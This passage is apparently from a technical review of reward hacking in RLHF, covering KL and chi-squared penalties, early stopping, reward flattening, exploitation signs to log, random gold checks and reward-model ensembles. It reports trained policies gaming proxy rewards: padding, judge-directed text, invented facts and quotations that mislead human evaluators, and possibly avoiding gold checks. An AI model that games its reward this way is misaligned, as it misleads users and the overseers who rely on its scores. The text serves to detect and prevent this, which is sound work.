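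Raising the probability of an output from q to p adds roughly p · log(p/q) to the KL divergence and p times the output's reward to the average reward. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of the output's rarity. Suppose the reward model's error has a heavy-tailed distribution and exceeds t with probability 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur in one in a million outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.08, and its average reward is at least 10 points higher. Even with a penalty weight of β = 100, the KL penalty would be only 8 points. Producing outputs with errors above a million 0.1 per cent of the time gives a divergence of 0.02 and raises the average reward by at least 1,000 points.

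If the errors are instead normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with KL divergence K can raise the average error by at most σ√(2K), an inequality that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof. With σ = 1 and K = 0.08, the average error can rise by at most 0.4 points, compared with 10.

For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility. The proof assumes that errors are independent of quality. If both are also normal with variance 1, then by the tilting formula the optimal policy raises the average of each by 1/β, so a weaker penalty increases both. With β = 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 4 points, 2 of which come from quality, at a KL divergence of 4.

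Independence is the harder condition to meet. In the padding example, the error is 3 on padded answers and 0 on careful ones. These errors are bounded, and therefore light-tailed, but they occur only on bad answers, which is why a KL penalty helped so little.

Kwa and colleagues searched for inputs with extreme scores and found that the tails of the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed error. Their theorem also concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. Training will almost never update directly on an output that appears once in a trillion samples. Rewards that sum a score for each step are a more plausible source of heavy tails. If a policy becomes more likely to continue a loop the longer the loop has run, very long answers are more common than under an exponential distribution, and the sum grows with every step. A limit on answer length or a bound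 on the total reward removes this tail.

### A penalty that rare answers cannot escape

Laidlaw and colleagues start from something a developer can measure, the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's answers. This correlation may vanish once the policy changes, so they asked how far the policy can move before it stops being informative. The distance that answers this is the *chi-squared divergence*,

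χ² = average over the starting policy's answers of ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 )²

Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. Changing the policy can raise the average of that error by at most √χ², by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Hence

gain in true reward ≥ [ gain in proxy − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ] / ρ

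If ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 ≈ 0.38. The errors only have to be uncorrelated with quality, which the rescaling ensures, and don't have to be independent of it.

The bound suggests a penalty on the chi-squared divergence in place of the KL divergence. In its simplest form, subtracting λ · χ² from the average reward, the best policy gives each answer the probability

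π₀(y) · ( 1 + (r(y) − r̄) / 2λ )

where r̄ is the average proxy reward at the start. The formula holds as long as no probability becomes negative. An answer's probability now grows in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The average true reward changes by the starting covariance of the two rewards divided by 2λ, so it rises whenever they are positively correlated at the start.

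In the running example, the correlation is 0.49 and the covariance is 0.165. With λ = 0.225, the best policy gives 67 per cent careful answers, 33 per cent padded ones and no rough ones. Its average gold reward is 0.67, compared with 0.37 under the best KL penalty. With a smaller λ, padded answers start to replace careful ones and the gold reward falls, so the developer still has to choose λ well.

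The two divergences differ most for answers that used to be rare. Between the third and sixth updates of the unpenalised run, when padded answers became dominant, the KL divergence rose from 0.55 to 2.47 and the chi-squared divergence from 1.2 to 15.7. In the heavy-tailed case, the shift with a KL divergence of 0.08 has a chi-squared divergence of 100.

That sensitivity also makes chi-squared hard to estimate for long texts. If training makes each of an answer's 1,000 tokens 1 per cent more probable, the ratio π/π₀ for the whole answer is about 21,000. A few such answers in a batch would dominate the estimate and make the updates very noisy. The penalty is practical for short answers, but for long reasoning a developer would have to limit the ratio or apply the penalty token by token, and the guarantee would then no longer hold exactly.

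### Choosing the penalty weight

Most developers start with a KL penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it acted like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalty left the gold reward unchanged but raised the proxy reward, which widened the gap between the two. They note that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against their largest non-reasoning judge with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the policy exploited the judge at every weight.

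With a penalty, the run settles instead of drifting further, which is useful if nobody is watching it. The curves can also help set the penalty weight, β. In these experiments the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. If its slope is c, penalised training maximises c · d − β · d², which is largest at d = c/(2β). To settle at the illustrative peak of d = 7.4 with a slope of 0.5, β should be about 0.034.

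The KL divergence is inversely proportional to the square of the penalty weight. Halving the right weight therefore quadruples the divergence and, by the table above, gives 61 per cent of the possible gain. Doubling it cuts the divergence to a quarter and gives 85 per cent of the gain, so a developer who is unsure of the right weight should choose the stronger penalty.

The slope has to come from a short run with the same algorithm and reward scale as the full run. GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a penalty weight of 0.01 in GRPO may correspond to a very different weight in PPO. If the run replaces its reference policy from time to time, as DeepSeek's did, the penalty no longer limits the distance from the original policy, so the developer has to log that distance separately.

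### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping needs no assumption about tails or correlations, but it needs gold judgements during training. In the running example it also beat every KL penalty, because careful answers were common at the start and became more common before there were enough padded answers to matter. A penalised run that trains until it settles loses the benefit of that early period.

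The peak is hard to see. If a developer judges 500 answers at each checkpoint and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two checkpoints' mean scores has a standard error of about 0.06. In the illustrative reinforcement-learning run, the gold reward falls by only 0.08 between the peak and double the peak's KL divergence, so the developer would often miss the decline until later. Judging answers to the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the noise. Because the curve is flat near the peak, the developer can also reasonably stop once the gold reward has clearly stopped rising, without waiting for proof that it is falling.

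*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for stopping at the first decline. It sets out conditions under which the gold reward in best-of-n and similar sampling methods has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger, so once the reward starts to fall, it won't recover. The result does not cover policy training, where a late, sudden rise in gold reward is also a reason to stop and read the answers. One of Liu and colleagues' policies produced such a rise by fooling the gold judge.

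### Flattening the reward

A bounded reward makes extreme proxy scores worth less. For preference reward models, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the answer's lead over a reference answer to the same prompt:

r′ = σ( r − r_ref )

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid of the difference between an answer's reward and a reference answer's reward is the predicted probability that a person prefers the answer to the reference. Increasing the difference from 3 to 6 raises this probability by less than 0.05. A policy trained to maximise it therefore gains a lot by catching up with a good reference answer, but once far ahead, it gains almost nothing by exaggerating features that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores are also least reliable for answers that are far ahead, because comparisons between ordinary answers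 contain few examples of them.

In the running example, let the reference be 0.45, the average score at the start. Careful, rough and padded answers then receive rewards of 0.63, 0.39 and 0.93. The padded answer's lead over the careful one is now only 1.2 times the careful answer's lead over the rough one, down from twice. With the same logit rule, and a step size of 8 to offset the smaller rewards, the gold average now peaks at 0.77 instead of 0.68. It reaches this peak at the fourth update and then falls, because the padded answer still has the highest score.

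Flattening never changes the order of two answers to the same prompt, so it has no effect on best-of-n and leaves the best policy of an unpenalised run unchanged. GRPO can also undo the flattening. When every answer to a prompt scores far above the reference answer, all the rewards are close to 1, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the tiny differences between them. A stronger reference answer moves the policy's scores back to the steep part of the curve. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also helps, because prompts on which the policy is already far ahead then have little influence on the update.

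Flattening the reward from a preference model has almost no downside, so it is sensible to do it from the start, along with a KL penalty and regular gold judgements. A success reward gains nothing from flattening because it is already bounded. With step scores, the bound has to apply to the total for the whole answer rather than to each step.

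## Telling real improvement from exploitation

A KL penalty and a flattened reward can slow exploitation, but the average proxy reward rises whether the answers are improving or the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model. To tell which is happening, a developer needs other measurements from the run, including at least one that training does not optimise.

### What to log during a run

The most informative log compares the proxy reward with a held-out measure on the same answers, which can come from a stronger reward model, a judge or human raters. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) had their policies answer the same 500 prompts every 10 training steps and scored the answers with both proxy and gold reward models. They also scored a tenth of the training samples with the gold reward model but did not use those scores in training. They chose the short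 interval after a pilot run in which the KL divergence passed 4 before the first check.

Measurements that take less work, such as mean length, can cover every answer. Harder questions may need longer answers, so it helps to also log the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt. If the high-scoring answers are mostly the long ones, training will lengthen answers whether or not the extra text is useful. With step scores, the developer should also log the number of steps and their average length. More and shorter steps suggest padding, while fewer steps suggest that the policy is merging steps or leaving work out.

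The share of answers cut off at the token limit can reveal growth in length that the mean does not. This share can rise because answers are getting longer or because the model is repeating itself endlessly, so the developer has to check the cut-off answers for repetition. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from OLMo 3 7B, a public model, after its preference training, and a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 41 per cent of them. Few of the cut-off answers were repetitive, and raising the limit to 3,400 tokens reduced the share to 26 per cent. Repetition is most dangerous in answers that earn a high reward, so its rate among those answers is worth plotting separately.

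Answers to the same prompt naturally become more alike as a policy masters that prompt. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, note that late in training a reward model often gives all the answers to a prompt nearly the same score, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Similarity between answers to unrelated prompts is a worse sign. Counting the most common openings and final answers is enough to reveal it.

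The table lists patterns that developers can watch for, including those from earlier experiments.

| Pattern | Flaw it uses | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Many empty steps | Step scores add up and are never negative | More steps, each of them shorter |
| Near-empty replies | The score covers only the text that is present | Fewer answers contain an extractable result |
| A whole solution in one step | Each extra step costs reward | Fewer steps at the same length |
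| Longer answers | Length went with preference in the training data | Reward rises with length within a prompt |
| Lists, headings, bold text | Formatted text scores higher | More formatting marks per answer |
| Invented details | The reward model cannot check facts | Descriptions of things that don't exist |
| Advice on where to look | Signs of diligence score higher | Fewer factual questions get an answer |
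| A stock phrase | The phrase itself raises the score | The same phrase on unrelated prompts |
| Mentioning everything relevant | Rubric points add up | A judge without the rubric prefers older answers |
| Text aimed at the judge | The judge believes claims in the answer | Answers mention grades, rules or their own quality |
| One answer to every question | Agreement earns reward, or the input lacks the needed facts | Final answers hardly vary |

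A few lines of code can count many of these signs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures format biases by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Other signs need a judge or a specially written test. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark of superficial qualities, including assertiveness, appeals to authority and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of answering independently).

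### Length as the classic case

Researchers noticed early on that training on human preferences made answers longer, but largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions ranked by votes) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences).

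One study sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each group. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1. Training raises both by 0.05 and increases the share of long answers from 20 to 80 per cent. The average score rises from 0.20 to 0.85, but only 0.05 of that gain, or about 8 per cent, comes from better scores at a given length.

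They also trained policies with no reward model at all, using the reward

1 − | length / L − 1 |

where L is a target length. The win rates below are against the starting policy, with language models as judges.

| Dataset | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
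| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2 per cent for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers after training were as short as those before it. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15 per cent. The Stack answers were already close to the token limit, so the policy could gain little reward by making them longer.

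The judges may also have favoured long answers, but that does not fully explain why the length-trained policies won. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave a win rate of only 48 per cent, although those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, which pushed the policy towards more descriptive text. If so, some of the added length was a real improvement. Longer answers are therefore a reason to compare quality at equal length, not proof of exploitation.

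The longer answer was preferred in only 56 to 63 per cent of the training pairs, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. The models learned little from most comparisons, and those they did learn confidently tended to be ones where the longer answer was preferred.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length bias in every reward model it tested, but several recent ones penalised long answers instead of favouring them. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. These models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a correct one. A developer who uses such a model should suspect exploitation when answers get shorter as much as when they get longer.

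The training data also does not reliably predict whether answers will get longer or shorter. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the shorter answer was preferred in 55.6 per cent of comparisons, but every policy trained on the resulting reward models wrote longer answers. One policy's answers grew from 218 tokens to 847.

### The policy that learned to apologise

Counts help only with patterns the developer thought to count. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed.

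The researchers also tested whether exploiting answers differ from normal ones in the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent text internally. For each of 100 prompts, they hand-picked eight answers from training that exploited the reward and eight that did not. They ran the answers through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged the last layer's hidden states over each answer's tokens, and compared answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists pointing in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploiting answers, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between an exploiting answer and a normal one.

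Because people had sorted the answers beforehand, the result does not show that hidden states would have revealed the exploit first. A simple comparison of the texts might also have separated the answers, since those with the same stock phrase share words. But with hidden states, the developer does not have to name the phrase in advance. A developer could save the hidden states of the starting policy's answers, look for new answers whose hidden states are far from all of these, and read those answers. The same fixed model should process both sets, since Huang and colleagues found that one answer's hidden states changed considerably between training steps. Real improvements can also look unusual, so someone still has to read the answers.

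### Proxies with equal accuracy

Wang and colleagues studied what policies learn from reward models that look equally good before training. They built policies and proxy reward models from versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first trained all three policies on the same example conversations. Each policy then wrote two answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and ranking the answers by gold reward produced about 111,500 comparisons. All the proxies were trained on comparisons from this pool.

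When trained on equal amounts of data, the Qwen proxy was 87 per cent accurate and the others about 79 per cent. The researchers therefore trained it on only 3,000 comparisons and the others on 20,000. The Qwen and Llama proxies they used for reinforcement learning were both 79.8 per cent accurate. The gold reward was the average score from two reward models with 8 billion parameters, one built on Qwen and one on Llama.

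They trained the Qwen and Llama policies against both proxies, with three random seeds for each of the four combinations. Each run lasted 600 steps and used RLOO with a KL penalty of 0.005. They used the OLMo models only in best-of-n tests.

To compare the two kinds of score, the researchers rescaled both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a common set of answers from the starting policies. The *capture index* is then

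1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

It is 0 if the gold reward rises as much as the proxy, 1 if the gold reward stays the same, and above 1 if the gold reward falls.

In the earlier example with careful, rough and padded answers, the proxy has a standard deviation of 0.74 on the starting policy's answers, and the gold reward has one of 0.46. By the third update, the proxy has risen by 0.75, or 1.01 standard deviations, and the gold reward by 0.38, or 0.83 standard deviations. The index is therefore 1 − 0.83/1.01 = 0.18. It reaches 0.64 by the fourth update and about 1.2 by the sixth, where it exceeds 1 because the gold reward has fallen below its starting level.

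The index covers everything since the start, so it is slow to show a recent decline. Between the third and fourth updates the gold reward falls, which makes the index for that interval alone greater than 1, but the overall index still includes the earlier gains. A developer should calculate both. The index is also unstable when the proxy has hardly moved, and Wang and colleagues calculate it only for proxy gains of at least 0.25. With 500 independent answers at each checkpoint, sampling error in the gold gain alone would give the index a standard error of about 0.25 when the proxy gain is 0.25, but only 0.03 once the proxy gain reaches 2.

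An index above zero does not necessarily mean that the policy has learned a trick, because the ordinary errors behind regressional Goodhart can also produce one. The two proxies had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward, which would give an index of 0.29 if the relation were linear. In best-of-n at a KL divergence of 4, the four combinations had indices close to 0.29, ranging from 0.24 to 0.37.

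### Gold reward that stopped rising

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the index was higher:

| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | Share of false gain removed by rewrites | Share associated with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 30% | 22% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 6% | 30% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 12% | 14% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 9% | 22% |

The false gain, which is the growth in the gap between proxy and gold reward, was larger for the Llama policy with both proxies. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its weaker starting point, which they think left less real quality to gain.

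In the first run with the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed level while the proxy reward kept rising. Across the four policy-proxy combinations, the gold reward fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The researchers attribute the small decline to the KL penalty, because the gold reward fell further in an extra run with a looser penalty than it did with tighter ones. This is another reason to stop training once the gold reward levels off, since a developer who waits for it to fall may end up training for the whole run.

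To find out what the proxies overrated, the researchers paired answers to the same prompt that had nearly equal gold rewards but very different proxy rewards. A judge model then described how the answers in each of 228 pairs differed. The answers with higher proxy rewards tended to have more formatting, bullet points, closing summaries, lists of outside resources and disclaimers. A developer can use this method without first guessing which features the proxy overrates.

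The researchers then wrote eight rules that each removed one behaviour and left the rest of the text unchanged, and rescored the answers. Together, the rules removed 6 to 30 per cent of the false gain. With the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, formatting alone accounted for 35 per cent, more than all eight rules removed together, because removing closing summaries usually lowered the gold reward more than the proxy reward. With the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4 per cent. Best-of-n showed no false gain from formatting, so a best-of-n test before training would have missed this exploit.

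The rules hardly changed length, so the researchers measured its effect differently. They compared answers from the three seeds to the same prompt at the same step, and estimated how the gap grew with length. They associated 14 to 30 per cent of the false gain with length, although this estimate overlaps with formatting and does not show that length caused the gain. Longer answers had a slightly higher gold reward from the Qwen policies and a lower one from the Llama policies, so the same length trend in the log could reflect elaboration in one run and padding in another.

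Formatting also increased in larger public models. Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B from before and after training on preferences. The share of formatted answers rose by 15 to 24 percentage points, then stayed level in a final stage that used correctness checks. This is consistent with the preferences causing the increase, but it does not show that the formatting was useless.

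### Invented facts and unanswered questions

Rewrites and length explained at most half of the false gain, so the researchers tested two behaviours that surface counts cannot detect. They asked about 300 nonexistent laws, studies, novels and similar things, where the honest answer is that the item cannot be verified. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

| Policy and proxy | Invents details | Leaves question unanswered | Answers correctly |
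|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Policies trained with the Qwen proxy invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, up from 83 to 95 per cent before training. The reward model therefore mostly preserved an existing fault and made it slightly worse. Among the starting policies' answers, the Qwen proxy scored those with invented details higher than those that admitted uncertainty.

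The Llama proxy caused a much larger change in behaviour. Policies trained on it left 67 to 98 per cent of the factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Correct answers to the ordinary questions fell from 35 to 2 per cent. A developer who tested only for invented facts would have missed this and called the Llama run a success, because the rate of invented facts fell from 95 to 30 per cent. Developers who test for one fault therefore also need a test that catches the easiest way of avoiding that fault.

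Sycophancy did not increase. The researchers sometimes included a user's suggested wrong answer in the question. Answers that followed the suggestion had much lower gold rewards than other answers, but about the same proxy rewards. The habit of following suggestions persisted but did not grow stronger in training, because neither proxy penalised it or gave it extra reward.

### Random gold checks during training

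Besides monitoring a run, gold scores can form part of the reward. Wang and colleagues tried this with the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy. Each answer had a probability *p* of a gold check. Unchecked answers earned the proxy reward, and checked ones earned

gold − F · max( 0, gap − τ )

where the gap is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, τ is a tolerance that 90 per cent of the starting policies' answers stayed within, and F sets the size of the fine. In the three main versions, *p* times F was always 1. An answer whose gap exceeded the tolerance by 0.5 therefore lost 2.5 points in one check out of five answers when *p* was 20 per cent, or 25 points in one out of fifty when *p* was 2 per cent. The average fine is 0.5 in both cases.

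Because the gold reward now influenced training, it was no longer a neutral measure. The researchers instead measured how often two judge models from another family, Gemma 4, preferred the final policy's answers to the starting policy's.

| Gold checks | Answers checked | Fine F | Judges' win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
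| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted | 8% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward throughout | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. When 2 per cent of answers were checked, a few very large penalties dominated the updates. The capture index halved, but the judges' assessments showed almost no improvement, which illustrates why a developer needs a new held-out measure once the old one enters the reward. Checking 5 per cent of answers gave most of the benefit. These runs did not divide advantages by their standard deviation. In GRPO, which does, one very large penalty would also shrink the differences between the advantages of the other answers in its group.

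The targeted checks covered answers that the Qwen proxy scored well above the Llama proxy. The researchers set the threshold to check 5 per cent of answers, but the share checked rose to 8.2 per cent as the policy changed and the two proxies disagreed more. Per check, targeting was about as effective as choosing at random. In the targeted run, 3.7 per cent more answers fell just below the threshold than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1 per cent in a run with random checks. That could mean the policy was learning to avoid checks, but the uncertainty range for the difference includes zero.

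Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so checking 5 per cent of them requires about 15,000 gold scores. A larger reward model is a practical way to get that many, but human ratings would be expensive. If a model supplies the scores, the whole approach depends on that model's quality.

### What a gold reward model can miss

Wang and colleagues' two gold models had a correlation of 0.925, but both come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so they may share errors that the correlation would not reveal. The Gemma judges provide a more independent check, and they agreed with the gold reward on about 86 per cent of pairs.

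Even so, the measures can disagree about a whole run. In one comparison, researchers used the lower of two scores from proxies of different families as the reward. The final gold reward was higher than in ordinary training (1.78 against 1.67), but the judges' win rate was lower (61.4 per cent against 66.6) and the final answers were longer (728 tokens on average against 424). The experiment does not establish which measure was right, and a developer using only one of them would have missed the disagreement.

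Choosing a gold model from another family removes one source of bias. The proxies scored answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than proxies from other families did. This bias can distort a comparison between a Qwen policy and a Llama policy. It matters less when comparing checkpoints of one policy, because a constant bias cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. The researchers also found no sign that a policy could exploit a proxy from its own family more easily.

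Models from different families can still learn the same faults from similar data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models typically rely on several superficial features at once, and that human annotators systematically reward sycophantic answers. Reading the answers also helps, but only if the reader can recognise a bad one. In one case, it exposed a policy that had fooled a gold judge with false justifications for its refusals.

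### When people are the gold measure

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model can make people worse at recognising its bad answers. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its choices. The reward came from either a general preference reward model or one trained on human evaluations of such arguments. They also trained a coding policy of the same size, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

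The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The last two columns show the percentages before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
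| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. With the specialised reward model, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. The trained policy supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

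Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the new policy's programs. The clear difference in hidden states that Huang and colleagues found for crude exploits may therefore not extend to subtle ones.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe a serious flaw in the experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that about 87 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models did not see the passages. The reward therefore could not track the truth, and the policy could only become more persuasive. When the researchers reran the original set-up, the trained policy gave the same letter in about 98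 per cent of its answers, which a simple count of the letters would have exposed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the version that used the general reward model, but with Llama 3.1, full passages and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the proxy reward rose. When they went back to truncated passages, the new policy learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or the written reasoning also mattered. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, the code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

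In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that cut-off inputs are common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitates evaluators who have no time to read it. This reasonably describes some training runs, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation. Its results are poor evidence that ordinary training misleads people by default, though they are still good evidence that people approve more wrong answers when a policy has trained on a reward that cannot distinguish true from false. The two proxies used by Wang and colleagues could not verify facts either.

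A developer who relies on human judgements should therefore give evaluators the source material and enough time to check it. The developer should also mix in questions with known answers and record how often evaluators approve a wrong answer at each checkpoint. About a hundred wrong answers per checkpoint would usually be enough to detect a rise as large as the one from 47 to 70 per cent. If that rate rises, higher approval is no longer evidence that the policy is improving.

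## Repairing a reward that is being exploited

Once a held-out measure shows that a policy is exploiting its reward, the developer can stop the run, strengthen the KL penalty, mix in problems with known answers or check random outputs against a gold measure. These steps leave the reward model unchanged, so it will keep overrating the same answers. A developer who wants to train for longer has to change the scores or what the policy learns from them. In both cases, restarting from the original policy is usually best, because Wolf and colleagues found overoptimised policies hard to recover.

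### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds make partly different mistakes. An *ensemble* scores each answer with several of them, so that fooling one is no longer enough. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

average: R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

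lowest score: min(R₁, …, R_k)

disagreement penalty: R̄ − λ · (average of (Rᵢ − R̄)²)

A policy can still raise the average score by exploiting errors in one reward model, if that model's score rises enough. The lowest score rises only if every model's score is above the previous minimum. The disagreement penalty subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight λ.

Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most ensembles combined five reward models with 44 million each. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, ensembles ended with a gold reward about 30 per cent higher than single reward models did on average, and about 75 per cent higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, using the plain average eventually led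 to overoptimisation, but using the other two rules did not.

In PPO, using the lowest score from several reward models or penalising their disagreement reduced overoptimisation without preventing it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2 for the same effect, and the policy improved much less. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

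Taking the lowest score in an ensemble can fail because preference training doesn't fix the overall level of each reward model's scores. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do, its score is always the lowest, and the ensemble is no better than that model alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Subtracting each model's score for a common reference answer would also work.

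### Three reward models with one shared flaw

Suppose a policy writes careful answers 30 per cent of the time, rough ones 60 per cent, padded ones 5 per cent and shallow lists 5 per cent. Only the careful answers are good. Reward model A overrates padded answers, and all three reward models overrate shallow lists. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | A | B | C | Average | Lowest | Disagreement penalty |
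|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Rough | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Padded | 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Shallow list | 0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The average still ranks padding above careful work. The other two rules correct that, but all three rank the list first. The disagreement penalty deducts almost nothing from the list because the models give it similar scores.

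With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the tilting formula gives the policy that training would end with. Trained on model A alone, the policy writes padded answers 78 per cent of the time, shallow lists 11 per cent and careful answers 9 per cent. Lists are much rarer than padded answers because model A scores padding higher. Trained on the ensemble's lowest score, the policy writes careful answers 39 per cent of the time and padded ones 2 per cent, but shallow lists rise to 48 per cent. The ensemble improves the policy a great deal, but the flaw its models share becomes the most highly rewarded one left.

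Eisenstein and colleagues found that flaws of this kind are common. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five random seeds at each size, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but two models with different pretraining ranked a different answer best out of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, including about answers that models with different pretraining scored lower. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in fine-tuning, so those ensembles were of the less varied kind.

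On a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat those of the starting policy in 85.3 per cent of comparisons. The win rate rose to 87.3 per cent when the scores of five reward models with shared pretraining were averaged, and to 90 per cent when the five were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, policies trained against ensembles of separately pretrained models also overoptimised least often.

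Ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting features that all members overrated. A policy trained against an ensemble to be helpful went from writing lists in a small share of its answers to writing them in about half. This increase could not have been predicted from the preference data, where only about 8 per cent of answers contained lists and lists were no more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length, whereas a policy trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries with few numbers.

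Coste and colleagues could hardly have detected flaws like these, because the gold model that supplied their labels also judged the results. If that model had favored answers with lists, the bias would have counted as correct. *Helping or Herding?* used human preferences, and the researchers found more exploitation when they replaced their fine-tuned evaluator with a general language model that had not been trained on those preferences.

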